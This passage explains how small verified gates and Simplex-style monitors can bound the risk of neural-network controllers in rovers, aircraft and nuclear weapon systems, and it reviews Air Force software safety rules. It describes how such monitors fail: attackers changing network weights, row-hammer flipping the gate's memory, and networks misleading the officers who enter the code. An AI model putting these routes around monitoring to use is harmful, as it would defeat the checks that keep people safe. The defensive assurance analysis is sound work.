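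The same problem arises in arguments for the safety of advanced AI. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines a claim that a company can detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its AI system offline within seven days. The claim allows one day for detection, five for revising the safety argument and one for the shutdown. If one team with one budget does all three jobs, late detection may also delay the other two.

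### A small gate around a neural network

Sandia's engineers would like to combine verified parts with cheaper or faster unverified ones, which Morris Wright and colleagues list among their research needs. The usual design for such a combination is the Simplex architecture, also called runtime assurance. A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the system. When a monitor detects danger, a simple, trusted controller takes over. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the trusted controller only has to keep the system safe or bring it back to safety, not do everything the network does.

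Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built this design for two machines: a motorized pendulum that must stay upright and a four-wheeled rover with a camera and a laser scanner. For the pendulum, they calculated a set of positions and speeds from which the simple controller can always restore balance. The monitor has to disconnect the network before the pendulum leaves this set, because the simple controller may not be able to restore balance afterwards. For the rover, the monitor enforced simpler limits, such as a maximum speed and a minimum distance from obstacles. In both cases, the backup prevented failures that the network would have caused. Experiments on two machines show that the mechanism can work, but they can't establish a failure rate of one in a million.

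The toy weapon controller allows an even simpler design. Suppose a network recommends turning the output on, and a small gate passes the recommendation only if someone has entered the right code. The gate has to satisfy

AG (output → code)

Engineers can prove this while letting the network's recommendation be true or false at any moment. The proof therefore requires no knowledge of how the network works and covers every possible set of weights, including weights that a particle or an attacker has changed, as long as the fault does not also affect the gate.

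If the network's failures and the gate's imperfection fit the two-channel model, the gate also reduces the testing needed. Without it, engineers would need about 3 million representative trials to show that the network wrongly calls for the output less than once in a million cases. With a gate whose chance of imperfection is one in 1,000, they would need only about 3,000, enough to show that the network errs less than once in 1,000 cases. But if an enemy found a way to make the network err every time, the bound on the combined system's risk would rise to one in 1,000, the gate's chance of imperfection.

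The aircraft industry uses similar reasoning. According to Littlewood and Rushby, its guidelines suggest that engineers can meet the most demanding software level, A, by combining a main channel of level C with a monitor of level A.

A gate can also cause harm by blocking the system when it should work. Littlewood and Rushby calculate that a one-in-1,000 chance of imperfection is good enough for a monitor that catches another channel's mistakes. Where a false alarm would have very serious consequences, they want the chance of imperfection for false alarms to be as low as one in a million, since the monitor alone decides whether to raise an alarm. If tests show that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise a false alarm, one in 1,000 may again be enough. The same tradeoff applies to weapons, because a weapon fails its "always" requirement when its gate wrongly blocks it.

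### When the gate believes the network

Suppose a rover's gate limits its speed to 2 meters per second, and its brakes slow it by 2 meters per second every second. The rover then needs

2² / (2 × 2) = 1 meter

to stop. If the gate checks the distance ten times a second, the rover can travel another 0.2 meters between checks. Braking whenever an obstacle is less than 1.2 meters ahead will therefore prevent a collision with any stationary obstacle. This rule is simple enough to prove, whatever the network does between checks.

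But if the gate gets the distance from a network that processes camera images, it will apply the rule correctly and the system will still hit a wall that the network wrongly estimated to be 3 meters away. The gate needs its own measurement, for example from a laser scanner that bypasses the network. Nesti and colleagues put the software that reads the sensors on the trusted side partly for this reason.

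A network's error can cause the gate to open by misleading the people who enter the code. Suppose a network wrongly reports an attack in one case out of 1,000, and officers who rely on the report enter the code for one in ten of these false reports. The gate then opens on a false report in one case out of 10,000, as its specification permits. That is 100 times the one-in-a-million risk that the two-channel formula gives for a gate with a one-in-1,000 chance of imperfection. A better proof of the gate would not reduce this risk. If the network's report is the officers' only evidence, the code no longer provides an independent check.

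*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for AI programs that propose changes to cloud computing systems. A gate can enforce the approval procedure, but whether a proposed change makes sense remains a matter of probability.

A gate that uses an independent sensor can still make the wrong decision if its designers misunderstood what the reading means. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor on the aircraft treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, and the monitor triggered an automatic reset that temporarily blanked the pilots' main instruments. Littlewood and Rushby emphasize that the monitor worked as intended, but that the property it checked was a poor sign of a real fault.

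### Sharing a chip, memory or power supply

Nesti and colleagues ran the network and the trusted software on one chip. A hypervisor, a small program that divides a computer into separate virtual machines, gave each side its own part of the memory and controlled how they exchanged data. It also limited how much the network could slow the trusted side by using the shared memory. Separate computers would provide stronger physical separation, but they take up more space, weigh more and use more power. Researchers have also used seL4 to separate trusted from untrusted software in drones.

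This kind of separation stops a faulty program from overwriting the gate's variables, provided the hypervisor and the hardware behave as expected. It does much less against physical faults that disturb both sides at once, such as a drop in the supply voltage. An attacker who controls the network's software might use row-hammer to flip bits in the gate's memory, if the network and the gate share a vulnerable memory chip. These possibilities all belong in the shared term of the two-channel formula, so a better proof of the gate's logic would not make them less likely.

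A separate chip with its own memory and power supply removes many of these links, but the two chips may still share a sensor or a specification, or be exposed to the same fire. Littlewood and Rushby leave hardware failures, which they consider better understood and less important than design faults, out of their basic model. That is often sensible for a reactor's control room. But in a severe weapon accident, a shared hardware failure may be so likely that the bound gives almost no assurance, and safety depends on the physical barriers described earlier.

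Designers can also undo separation by letting the main system control when the monitor's alarms take effect. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfer had a fault that prevented its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarms unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, since the fuel computers had better data. Investigators later recommended that the separate device always be able to trigger a warning.

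### What Air Force rules ask for

The US Department of the Air Force's manual *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020, revised 2022) applies to programs and chip logic that handle data used to target, arm, launch, release, authorize or monitor a nuclear weapon. It also applies to other software that exchanges data with them. A neural network separated from a weapon by a gate would therefore probably still be covered, because it would exchange data with the gate.

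The manual allows some exemptions for software that controls essential facilities. One applies if a software failure can't reduce safety and other design features protect the facility from such a failure. The program office should document those features, and the Air Force Safety Center judges whether a failure could affect safety. A developer's claim that a gate makes the network harmless would need similar evidence.

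The rules also require the program manager, when the safety center asks for it, to appoint a verification organization that the center agrees is independent of the developers. This can reduce the doubt about the specification, which dominated the numerical example, because a second team may question a requirement that the first team misread. It helps less if both teams start from the same faulty document.

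The manual warns against treating software in isolation from its hardware. The Air Force accepts the Department of Energy's approval of software for the department's own equipment only if the software runs under the same conditions as when it was approved, including the same type of processor, clock rate, operating system and compiler. If engineers moved a proved gate from such equipment to an Air Force computer that also ran a neural network, the program office would have to start a new certification, even if the gate's code were unchanged.

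The Air Force was rewriting the manual in June 2025 and expected to publish a new version later that year, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025).
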